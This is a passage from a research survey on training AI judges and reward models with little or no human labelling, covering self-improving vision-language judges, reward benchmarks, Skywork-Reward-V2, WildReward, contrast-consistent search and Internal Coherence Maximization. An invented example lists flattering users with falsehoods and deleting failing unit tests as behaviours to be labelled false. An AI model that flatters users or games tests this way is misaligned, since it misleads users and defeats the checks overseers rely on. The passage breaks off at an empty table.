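Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, extended the approach to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Their seed model was Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, and they started from 100,000 image prompts. They fixed the order of the answers in two ways:

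- For captions and other long answers, the model rewrote an answer to include errors, such as a wrong colour or number, while keeping its style and length.
- For questions with short answers, the model answered 16 times. The most common answer became the better one, provided that at least five answers agreed, and a random different answer became the worse one.

The model then judged each pair in both orders. The researchers kept its judgments only if both were correct, which was true of 19% of the data at first and 43% by the fourth round. They fine-tuned the model on these judgments and repeated the process.

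After four rounds, the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench had risen from 38.3% to 53.8%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53.6%) and the much larger Llama-3.2-90B (53.9%). On Multimodal RewardBench it rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%, against 72.1% for Claude. A judge that guessed once per pair would get about 50%, so the final scores are low, and some of the improvement may come from steadier verdicts rather than better perception. The safety score hardly changed (31.7% to 32.9%), which Lin and colleagues attribute to the lack of harmful content in the training pairs.

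A trusted signal didn't always make better training data. When the researchers replaced the majority answers with the datasets' correct answers, the judge did worse on reasoning and visual question answering. This was partly because more pairs passed the filter with majority answers, but majority answers kept a smaller advantage even with equal amounts of data. The researchers still relied on human labels to decide when to stop training, which they did when scores on the two benchmarks levelled off.

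### Harder tests

By 2025 many evaluators scored above 90 on RewardBench, and the differences between their scores no longer meant much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably come with better scores on newer tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) even found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results when the models supplied the rewards for training.

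That paper introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. PPE Preference measures agreement with people's tastes, using about 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. PPE Correctness contains about 12,700 pairs from benchmarks in maths, science, code, general knowledge and instruction following, where the right answer can be checked without relying on taste.

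*JudgeBench* (2024) also bases its labels on correctness. Its main set is 350 pairs of answers that GPT-4o wrote to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that even strong models such as GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing as judges. With only 350 pairs, a score difference of less than about five points could easily be chance.

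*RM-Bench* (2024) measures whether style distracts an evaluator from content. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each of its roughly 1,300 prompts has three good and three bad answers, one of each in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed formatted text. Comparing each good answer with each bad one gives nine pairs. The Hard score covers the pairs in which the good answer has the plainer style. Malik and colleagues classify the labels as based on correctness rather than on human or model preferences.

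RewardBench 2's labels come from several sources. Programs check whether an answer follows a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". In the factuality category, two language models must agree on whether an answer is accurate. People checked every example in maths and safety. In the Focus category, which has 495 prompts, a model altered the prompts to produce the worse answers, and people checked the method but not every example. A judge trained on altered prompts should have an advantage in this category. RewardBench 2 came out after EvalPlanner and J1, and Liu and colleagues' comparison gives no score on it for either.

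It may be possible to test judges without labels too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured only whether a judge contradicts itself, for example by changing its verdict when the answers swap places. Across 13 models, scores on this measure had a rank correlation of 0.89 with scores on RewardBench 2. The measure is useful for spotting bad judges, but it can't replace a trusted test, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent even when that answer was worse.

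### Two ways of using human feedback

The strongest open reward models of 2025 were trained on both human and machine labels. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, which produced about a million pairs over eight rounds, people carefully labelled some pairs, and language models labelled others after seeing similar human-labelled examples. The researchers also looked for new pairs resembling those that the current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, which was fully automated, a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs helped determine which of the remaining public pairs to trust.

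In experiments on this process, filtering the data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The benefit depended heavily on how people worked. The gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 with written guidelines for each pair, and 3.2 with search engines, code execution and help from language models. These figures come from a single round of the process, but they suggest that careful checking helped far more than human opinion alone.

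In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on human feedback that had not been collected as labels. They used users' reactions in WildChat, the collection of conversations that also supplied prompts for EvalPlanner and J1. A reply such as "that's wrong, the function still crashes" is evidence about the previous answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b sorted the replies into five levels of satisfaction. After dropping the unclear ones, the researchers used the remaining 186,000 examples to train 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 to predict the level.

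WildReward has no annotated pairs, but it still relies on human judgment in the form of users' reactions. Those reactions were sometimes misleading, because users often complained when a model rightly refused a dangerous request. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b look for such cases, and it corrected about 572 of them. Without those corrections, the 4B model's accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

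### The scores side by side

The table combines results from Whitehouse, Liu and Peng and their colleagues. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B is NVIDIA's reward model trained on human labels from HelpSteer2. For judges that compare two answers, the last column gives the average accuracy over the two answer orders where available. The brackets show the share of pairs they got right in both orders.

| Evaluator | Date | Where the order came from | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
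|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **70B models** | | | | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted | 2024 | No judge training | 85.4 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 65.7 | – (48.6) |
| EvalPlanner, Llama 3.3 | Jan 2025 | Altered prompts, known answers | 93.8 | 82.1 | 65.6 | 70.2 | – (56.6) |
| J1-Llama-70B | May 2025 | Altered prompts, known answers | 93.3 | 82.7 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 70.8 (60.0) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 2024 | Human labels | 93.9 | 72.2 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
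| **8B models** | | | | | | | |
| J1-Llama-8B | May 2025 | Altered prompts, known answers | 85.7 | 73.4 | 60.3 | 59.2 | 57.3 (42.0) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 2024 | 80,000 public pairs, mixed labels | 93.1 | 64.7 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | July 2025 | Human and AI curation | 96.4 | 92.8 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | July 2025 | Human and AI curation | 93.7 | 82.6 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
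| WildReward-8B | Feb 2026 | Users' reactions | 86.0 | 77.2 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 66.0 |

J1-Llama-70B matches Nemotron on RewardBench and beats it on every other test, if JudgeBench is scored as the average over both orders. At 8B, J1 trails the older Skywork model, which also started from Llama 3.1 8B, on every test except RM-Bench. Perhaps an 8B model can't reason well enough for written judgments to help. Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters, beats the 70B judges on every test in the table.

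Several things make these comparisons unfair, and they don't all favour the same side.

The JudgeBench figures are the easiest to misread because they mix two scoring rules. Guessing gets a reward model 50%, since the order of the answers can't affect it, but gets only 25% for a pairwise judge that has to be right in both orders. Liu and colleagues list J1's 60.0 beside reward models' ordinary accuracy, which makes J1 look about ten points worse than it would with a single random order. RM-Bench has a similar problem. Saha and colleagues say they required both orders to be right, while Whitehouse and colleagues say they used one, so the small gap between EvalPlanner and J1 doesn't show which is better.

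J1 also learned from far less data than Skywork-Reward-V2 (22,000 pairs versus 26 million), so the table can't show how well constructed pairs would work at the same scale. On the other hand, J1 reasons for about 500 tokens per comparison, while a reward model produces its score directly, and J1-Llama-70B started from a newer model than Nemotron did.

Prompts and settings also affect scores. GPT-4o scores 57.6 on PPE Correctness in Whitehouse and colleagues' table and 67.1 in Liu and colleagues' table, a larger gap than most of the differences between training methods.

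### The leading scores in 2026

Skywork-Reward-V2 was still at or near the top a year later. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) describes a judge that is built on the newer Qwen3.5-27B and uses evaluation criteria packaged as a "skill" for an AI agent. The paper reported that this judge averaged 86.2 across RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 85.6 for Skywork's 8B model. The comparison left out an experimental Skywork model that had also learned from discarded pairs with their order reversed, and whose published scores on the same three tests average 88.6.

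*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), also from June, reports an average score over three benchmarks of 90.3 for Skywork and 87.2 for a judge that uses learned rubrics. As late as September, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reprinted Skywork's RM-Bench results, in which the experimental model scored highest, at 96.0. So Skywork, the best-documented leader, used a lot of machine labelling, but human-verified examples guided it throughout.

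On questions with definite answers, though, a general model that reasons well can be a better judge than a specialised reward model. In Liu and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest effort setting, compared with 83.4 for the best Skywork model, which was trained on millions of preferences.

### Where label-free judges match human-labelled ones

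Label-free judges do best where one answer is right and the other is wrong. J1-Llama-70B beat Nemotron by almost ten points on PPE Correctness. Compared with its seed model, J1 gained 12.9 points on the MATH part of the test and between 4.7 and 6.9 on the other four parts, so the maths pairs in its training data may explain much of its strength. However, it also improved on code and science, for which it had no answer key.

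The altered-prompt pairs seem to have helped less with this kind of task. In Saha and colleagues' tests, a version of the Self-Taught Evaluator trained without maths pairs scored 48.3 on JudgeBench, about the same as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with prompting alone (50.3). It did better on RM-Bench, scoring 73.6 to the prompted model's 64.9. EvalPlanner's JudgeBench results are mixed. The version built on Llama 3.1 hardly improved (50.9), while the one built on Llama 3.3 gained eight points.

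EvalPlanner is also less influenced by style than Nemotron. On the Hard pairs, where the good answer was plainer than the bad one, EvalPlanner chose correctly 84.3% of the time and Nemotron only 47.8%. When the good answer was the more elaborate one, EvalPlanner scored 81.1% and Nemotron 92.2%, which suggests that Nemotron was partly rewarding presentation. Human feedback doesn't have to cause this problem, since WildReward-8B scored 69.7% on the Hard pairs and Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 86.5%.

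Judges trained on constructed pairs also do well at checking explicit instructions. On 205 pairs in which only one answer met every constraint in the prompt, EvalPlanner scored 65.4 and J1 scored 69.3. Skywork-Critic, a judge of the same size trained on 80,000 preference pairs, scored 52.2. The gap is wide, although the test is small and Saha and colleagues built it themselves.

Safety scores depend on the seed model and the training pairs. EvalPlanner scored 93.0 on RewardBench's Safety category, level with Skywork-Critic's 93.1, while Lin and colleagues' image judge barely improved on safety. In the 2026 rubric comparison, the judge scored 72.4 on safety in RewardBench 2, against 96.7 for Skywork, whose training included preference data made for safety.

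The clearest weakness is in predicting which of two acceptable answers people will prefer. J1-Llama-70B scored 66.3 on PPE Preference, only 0.4 points above its seed, and EvalPlanner scored slightly below that seed. Nemotron, trained on the usual kind of human labels, did no better, at 64.2. People's votes are noisy, and Feng and colleagues found that human judges contradicted themselves on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 77.3 with 8 billion parameters. Some of its lead may come from public training data that resembles the test. Still, there was more to learn about people's preferences than the judges learned from constructed pairs. This makes sense, because a planted flaw or a wrong maths answer contains no information about which of two good answers someone would like more.

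## Internal Coherence Maximization: labels inferred from a model's own consistency

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) searches for the labels for a set of examples that fit together best according to a pretrained model, meaning one trained to predict text but not trained on instructions or human preferences. It doesn't use an altered prompt or an answer key, which set the order of the pairs that Meta's judges learned from. Wen, Ankner and colleagues at Anthropic, universities and other research groups developed the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They reason that a pretrained model has already picked up concepts like correctness and helpfulness from its training text, so later training only needs to bring them out, which they call elicitation.

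The main worry is that many sets of labels can each be internally consistent, while people may have wanted only one of them. Researchers first encountered this problem with an older method.

### Contrast-consistent search and the salience problem

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS answers yes–no questions from a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text.

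1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For "Are cats mammals?", the first text is true and the second is false.
2. Record the activations for both texts. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the final word itself no longer separates them.
3. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns an activation into a probability p that the text is true. The training uses no labels and lowers the loss

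(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term pushes one of the probabilities towards 0, because otherwise the probe could make the first term zero by outputting 0.5 for everything.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt contained wrong answers to earlier questions. In one model, these wrong answers cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

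Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes–no property of the questions can satisfy this loss, although the method rests on the idea that few features other than truth do. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and take a probe that gives h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The first term becomes (h − h)² = 0. The second is the smaller of h and 1 − h, squared, which is also 0. The loss is therefore zero whether h means "the answer is yes" or "the question has an even number of words".

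Which property the probe finds then depends on which one stands out most in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues put "Banana" or "Shed" at random after each film review, accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes had sorted the reviews perfectly by the random word. In a less artificial version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. (They may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, as the researchers point out.)

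This is the salience problem. An unsupervised method finds the most prominent consistent feature, which may not be the one people want. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem. A capable model can represent what other people believe, and someone's mistaken beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth.

### The ICM score

ICM uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. Each example is a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", which needs the label "True" or "False". For a labelled set D, the score is

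U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

P measures mutual predictability, or how well the labels predict one another. For each claim, the pretrained model is prompted with all the other claims and their labels, and it assigns a probability to this claim's label. P is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. I counts contradictions under a simple rule. For example, two solutions to one maths problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ, and A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The weight α usually starts at 50.

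Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements about honesty and unit tests, for which the labels false, true, false, true score highly. Here is a simplified version with invented statements and probabilities:

1. An assistant should tell users what they want to hear, even if it is false.
2. An assistant should tell users the truth, even if they won't like it.
3. When code fails its unit tests, the best fix is to delete the tests.
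4. When code fails its unit tests, the best fix is to correct the code.

Statements 1 and 2 contradict each other, and so do 3 and 4.

| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label given the rest | α·P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.9 | −21.1 | 4 | −25.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.8 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
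| False, true, true, false | 0.4 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |

The bottom row favours honesty but also deleting tests, so its labels predict one another badly. All-true labels are easy to predict because they repeat, and only the penalty for contradictions puts them behind. (I is 4 because the sum counts each contradictory pair twice.)

The third row reverses every label in the top row and is just as consistent. It scores lower only because the pretrained model more readily labels the honest statement "true".

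### Searching for the best labels

Trying every set of labels for 2,560 examples is impossible, so the algorithm improves one set step by step.

1. It gives random labels to eight examples. With none, the model has too little context to understand the task. Labelling everything at the start often trapped the search in a poor solution.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest. It can also pick an example that already has a label, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
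3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent ways of labelling that pair and chooses the one with the highest score. Wen and colleagues added these repairs because the penalty alone left many contradictions.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by some amount d, it still keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and falls slowly to about 1. A drop of 5 points has a 61% chance of surviving at the start, but less than 1% near the end.
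5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for the whole dataset, the researchers fine-tune the pretrained model on the labels.

The method starts from random labels, but in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, even starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why a method like this can work. They define the coherence of a set of labels as its joint log probability, which is the log probability of the first label, plus that of the second given the first, and so on. They prove that, for a learner that has some true labels and also prefers coherent labellings, a worst-case bound on accuracy is best when the probabilities come from the closest available approximation to the process that produced the true labels. They argue that in practice this approximation is a pretrained model. The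 supervision therefore comes from pretraining, and the method should succeed to the extent that the model's predictions match the truth.

ICM's score differs slightly from the joint probability of the labels. The first label in the joint probability has no other labels to support it, so calling statement 1 true would lower the joint probability. ICM scores each label given all the others, so a uniform labelling can score well even if it is wrong. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule against contradictions on one dataset of preference pairs, the search almost always ended with every pair given the same label.

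### Accuracy against known and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with pretrained Llama 3.1 models on four tasks:

- GSM8K: deciding whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct
- TruthfulQA: deciding whether an answer to a question that invites a common misconception is correct
- Alpaca: deciding which of two answers to a user is more helpful and harmless
- Author gender: deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote, which the bloggers had reported themselves

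The table gives test accuracy after training on different labels. The last column is for a CCS probe, using the layer and direction with the highest accuracy.

| Task | Known or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 (known) | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (known) | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (human) | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 80.5 (known) | 79.7 | 77.0 | – |

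ICM comes within about a point of known labels on three tasks and beats human labels on the fourth, Alpaca. One person labeled each Alpaca training pair, while the test labels were the majority view of four people. So ICM beat quick individual judgments, an easier standard than the careful annotation behind the best reward models.

Identifying an author's gender is the most interesting case, because people are bad at it. Five annotators got 60% on the test pairs, while the model reached nearly 80% with ICM, which was given no answers. This is some evidence that the method can do better than human labels would allow, at least when the model already has the skill.

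Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, later took the method apart and found several reasons for caution.

On TruthfulQA, the contradiction rule uses the correct labels, because it forces answers with the same true label to get the same predicted label. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are among the wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. Once the model rejects London, the rule makes it reject the other two. The 90.9 is therefore not a label-free result. This label leakage may not explain most of the gain, though, since Wen and colleagues found that TruthfulQA accuracy fell only moderately without the rule.

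Much simpler methods also do nearly as well. Showing the model only two examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Bootstrapping, which puts the model's predictions from one round into the prompts for the next, closed 83–100% of it when combined with a consistency rule. Some of ICM's apparent gain over direct prompting came from a formatting error. The original prompts ended with a space, which makes Llama more likely to output a number next.

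ICM was hard to reproduce. Using the official code and settings, Shrivastava and colleagues saw label accuracy on Alpaca climb to about 75%, then collapse to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. They could not have stopped at the peak without correct labels to identify it. The search also took hours for 256 examples on four high-end processors, because every step predicts all the existing labels again.

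The match with known labels may also depend on having little data. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, training on known labels gained roughly ten points on GSM8K and Alpaca, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to near chance. They didn't run ICM at that size, but the result makes sense if a model can learn new things from a large labelled dataset, while elicitation only brings out what it already knows.

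Results on moral questions are similar. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used ICM to label everyday moral judgments, and its labels agreed with crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time for each of four models. On a second benchmark, ICM raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on comparing how pleasant two outcomes are. Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM's labels denied people basic rights in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 9.9% for chat models. That figure is weaker evidence because the right answer in this test is always to affirm the right, so a search that drifted towards labelling everything "true" would also look unbiased.

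### Training an assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train reward models and then assistants. The two versions of their paper describe different experiments and results.

The first version, from June 2025, started with nearly 400,000 examples from the preference data for Claude 3.5 Haiku, without the human labels. ICM labelled 6,000 of them, and a reward model trained on those 6,000 then labelled the rest. The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels. Both reward models were based on Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers then trained two assistants from the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku for 20,000 episodes each (an episode is one attempt, which is then scored). The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons with the human-supervised one. Both assistants were far behind the public Claude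 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of comparisons with the human-supervised one.

The later version used Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 preference pairs. The pairs were too long for many to fit in one prompt, so the researchers fine-tuned the model instead of prompting it. The model first labeled every pair. The researchers then split the data into parts, trained the model on all but one, and used it to relabel the one left out. When labels contradicted each other, they kept the one the model was most confident in and changed the others to match.

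This time the reward model trained without human labels averaged about 79% on RewardBench, lower than one trained on human labels. Much of the difference came from two hard groups of pairs. In one of them, on maths, most of the reward models were close to guessing, while the human-supervised one reached 66%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than human supervision. So in this comparison the stronger model made better use of good human labels, which doesn't fit the simple view that human supervision matters less as models improve. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human supervision once models are far better than people at the task.

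After 250,000 episodes of training, the two Claude 4 Sonnet assistants performed equally well on average. The one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at maths and code, as the reward model's scores would suggest. In maths and code, known answers and code execution could provide a trusted signal without human preferences.

A production reward model graded both assistants, so the result depends on what that model learned from. Anthropic has said that it trained Claude Sonnet 4 with human feedback, Constitutional AI and training on selected character traits, but that doesn't explain how it built its reward models. The grader probably learned partly from human preferences. If so, the final test still relied partly on human judgment. The grader might have favoured the human-supervised assistant because of similar training data, which would make the tie more impressive.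 It might also have shared errors with the other assistant's reward model, since evaluators from one developer can make the same mistakes.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues built one task that they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem counted as the better one. The pretrained model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

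No method could have succeeded, because the preference appeared nowhere in the instructions or the examples. The failure matters because it is hidden in ICM's results, since the search can still find labels that predict one another well using the model's existing standard for a good poem. A company's rules about what its assistant should refuse could be just as idiosyncratic, and people would need to write them down. Even then, the model might apply a more familiar rule that resembles the written one.

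### Stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (February 2026) tested what happens when a more familiar feature competes with the one in the instructions. They argue that the usual test sets are too easy because nothing in them stands out more than the truth, about half the examples are correct, and every question has an answer.

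They used bootstrapping as a stand-in for ICM, since it had produced labels of similar accuracy with far fewer resources. Unlike ICM, bootstrapping doesn't optimise ICM's score or repair contradictions. They also tested CCS and principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most. They didn't fine-tune any models.

**Features more salient than truth.** For each GSM8K problem, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. Canavan and colleagues added a line saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than two.

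ICM's contradiction rule probably wouldn't fix this. The professor never supports both answers, so labels that follow the professor contain no contradictions.

The researchers also used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On a set of news comments, most methods were asked to find sexually explicit comments but produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The stand-in was the exception and followed the instruction. So it doesn't always label by the most prominent feature, but nobody could have known in advance which dataset it would fail on.

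**Unbalanced data.** Another GSM8K test varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0 to 100%. When every solution was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data because of the normalisation step. In that case, every text ending in "True" is true and every text ending in "False" is false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words.

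The methods did at least as well when every solution was wrong as they did with balanced data, although by the same argument they should also have failed there. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Bootstrapping has a different weakness. Shrivastava and colleagues' version required half the examples in each prompt to have the label "True", which assumes a balance between true and false examples that nobody can check without labels.

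**Questions without an answer.** The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as views on gun rights. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores and opinions scores in between. The researchers measured what share of the total variation in scores was variation among the maths scores. This share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of claim alike, and approaches 100% if the opinions all get similar middling scores.

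Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, though some would still rank a right solution above a wrong one more than 80% of the time. Good accuracy on the maths therefore didn't mean that a method could recognise a question it shouldn't answer confidently. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, adds that the stand-in ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct.

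### Attempted remedies

When a prominent feature causes the problem, one solution is to remove it. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed grouping similar pairs of activations and normalising each group separately. Pairs in which Alice likes the film would form one group and pairs in which she dislikes it another, so subtracting each group's average should remove her opinion. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems with the professor's answer and found no appreciable gain.

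They had more hope for two other ideas. One was to train a probe on unlabelled hard examples together with labelled easy ones, which were simple comparisons of numbers. The easy labels were meant to rule out features unrelated to truth. The other was to combine up to 256 probes, in case at least some had found the right feature, and weight each by its agreement with the majority or its accuracy on the easy questions.

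The combined PCA probes tracked factual accuracy rather than political leaning on the fact-checked statements, but they failed on the news comments. No method worked reliably across all the tests. Two of these variants also depend on labelled easy questions, so they still need a trusted signal, though one that is easier to obtain.

### Checking how the model reads the criterion

ICM uses less human judgment than earlier methods. The main experiments start from pretrained models, so, unlike with the Self-Taught Evaluator, no preference labels enter through the seed model. Wen and colleagues adjusted α based on the search's speed, without looking at validation labels. People still chose the contradiction rules and wrote the criterion, which for the first assistant was "which response is more helpful, harmless, and honest?"

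The researchers write in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary for Anthropic's website, that the method "does not obviate the need for human input" because it gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves. In the paper, they add that people must still check whether the model interprets a written principle as intended.

This is a small burden on tasks that people can judge. A hundred carefully labelled examples are enough to distinguish a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is guessing. ICM could replace thousands of training labels with a modest test set, provided the test set includes cases where a more salient feature might determine the labels instead.

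The check is much weaker on tasks that people can't judge reliably, which are the tasks Wen and colleagues designed the method for. Suppose that, when guessing an author's gender, people are right 60% of the time and ICM's labels are right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. They would agree on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of examples, barely more than the 50% expected from random labels. A model that had learned to copy people's mistakes would almost always agree with them but be right only 60% of the time, so the worse model would score higher on the human check.

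People could instead check examples easy enough for them to judge. This works only if the model applies the same criterion to hard examples, and in Canavan and colleagues' tests, training on easy questions didn't reliably carry over to harder ones.

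## Reward models trained on altered captions and unlabelled text

With ICM, people state a criterion in words and hope the model applies it. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, set the criterion through the training pairs instead. They used a program to change facts in image captions, then trained a reward model to score each original above its altered copy. No person or model compared the captions. The experiments also showed that two reward models with almost the same benchmark score can reward different things.

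### One changed fact

The reward model is a small addition to Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images and text. Li and colleagues kept Qwen3-VL's own weights frozen during training.

1. They start with a caption that a person wrote for an image, such as "two brown horses beside a red fence".
2. A program changes one word, giving "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The length and style stay the same, but the caption is now wrong about the image.
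3. The frozen model reads the image with each caption. The researchers record the activations at one intermediate layer and average them over the caption.
4. They multiply each of these numbers by a weight and add up the results, which gives the caption's score. The weights form what researchers call a linear head, and they are the only thing that training changes. The 2B version has 2,048 of them.
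5. Training lowers the Bradley–Terry loss. It takes eight pairs at a time and compares every original with every altered caption, which makes 64 comparisons.

The program made a small substitution like the one above in half the pairs. In the others, it changed several such words, shuffled the sentences and dropped some, attached the end of another caption, or used another image's caption. Making 22,000 pairs took ten seconds on one processor core.

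Asking a model to write the worse caption would also avoid human labels, but the two captions might then differ in author, length and style as well as in accuracy. Li and colleagues tried this by training a head to score human captions above a model's captions of the same images. It ranked only 36% of pairs correctly on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing gets 50%. The head had learned to recognise human writing, which hurt its accuracy on a test where models wrote both answers. When it chose among 16 captions, its picks mentioned absent objects more often than random picks did.

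In another test, the researchers altered a model's own captions instead of human ones, and the head trained on these pairs scored 68.9%, the same as the equivalent head trained on human captions. So the method doesn't depend on human-written captions, at least on this benchmark. It seems to matter more that both captions in a pair have the same author, which was also true of the Self-Taught Evaluator's pairs.

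### Why the worse captions decide what the model rewards

Suppose a reward model could give any score to any caption. Li and colleagues prove that comparing captions from different pairs then leads to the score

s(x, y) = (1/β) · log(p(y|x) / q(y|x)) + C

where x is the image and prompt, and y is the caption. The probability of y among the better captions is p, and its probability among the worse ones is q. (β is a fixed scaling factor and C is a constant.) This is a density ratio: a caption scores highly if it is more typical of the better group than of the worse one. Anything equally common in both groups cancels out. The score therefore measures accuracy only if accuracy is what separates the groups, and if authorship separates them too, the score rewards authorship.

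A simplified example in the paper shows why captions of other images make poor training pairs. Suppose every caption has a topic and comes in a correct or an incorrect version, and 90% are correct whatever the topic. Captions taken from other images are then also correct 90% of the time, so correctness adds log(0.9/0.9) = 0 to the score, and the reward model learns only whether the topic suits the image. If the caption treated as worse instead has the same topic but the opposite correctness, the correct version is treated as better in 90% of pairs and scores log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 higher. The reward model therefore learns to prefer correct captions even if some of the originals are wrong, as long as most are right.

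The experimental results are consistent with this. A 2B model trained only on other images' captions ranked 99% of such pairs correctly, but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%.

The formula is only a guide to what the real head learns, because the proof leaves out the comparisons between a caption and its own altered copy, which are eight of the 64, and a linear head can't represent every possible score. For a linear head with a standard penalty on large weights, Li and colleagues prove that the weights follow the average difference between better and worse activations, with pairs the head still gets wrong counting for more. Different pairs can therefore produce a different reward. Training for twice as long, or on four times as many pairs of the same kind, changed benchmark accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

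### Scores on three benchmarks

The table gives percentages of pairs ranked correctly. MMRB2 is the successor to Multimodal RewardBench, and its column is an average over four tasks.

| Evaluator | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
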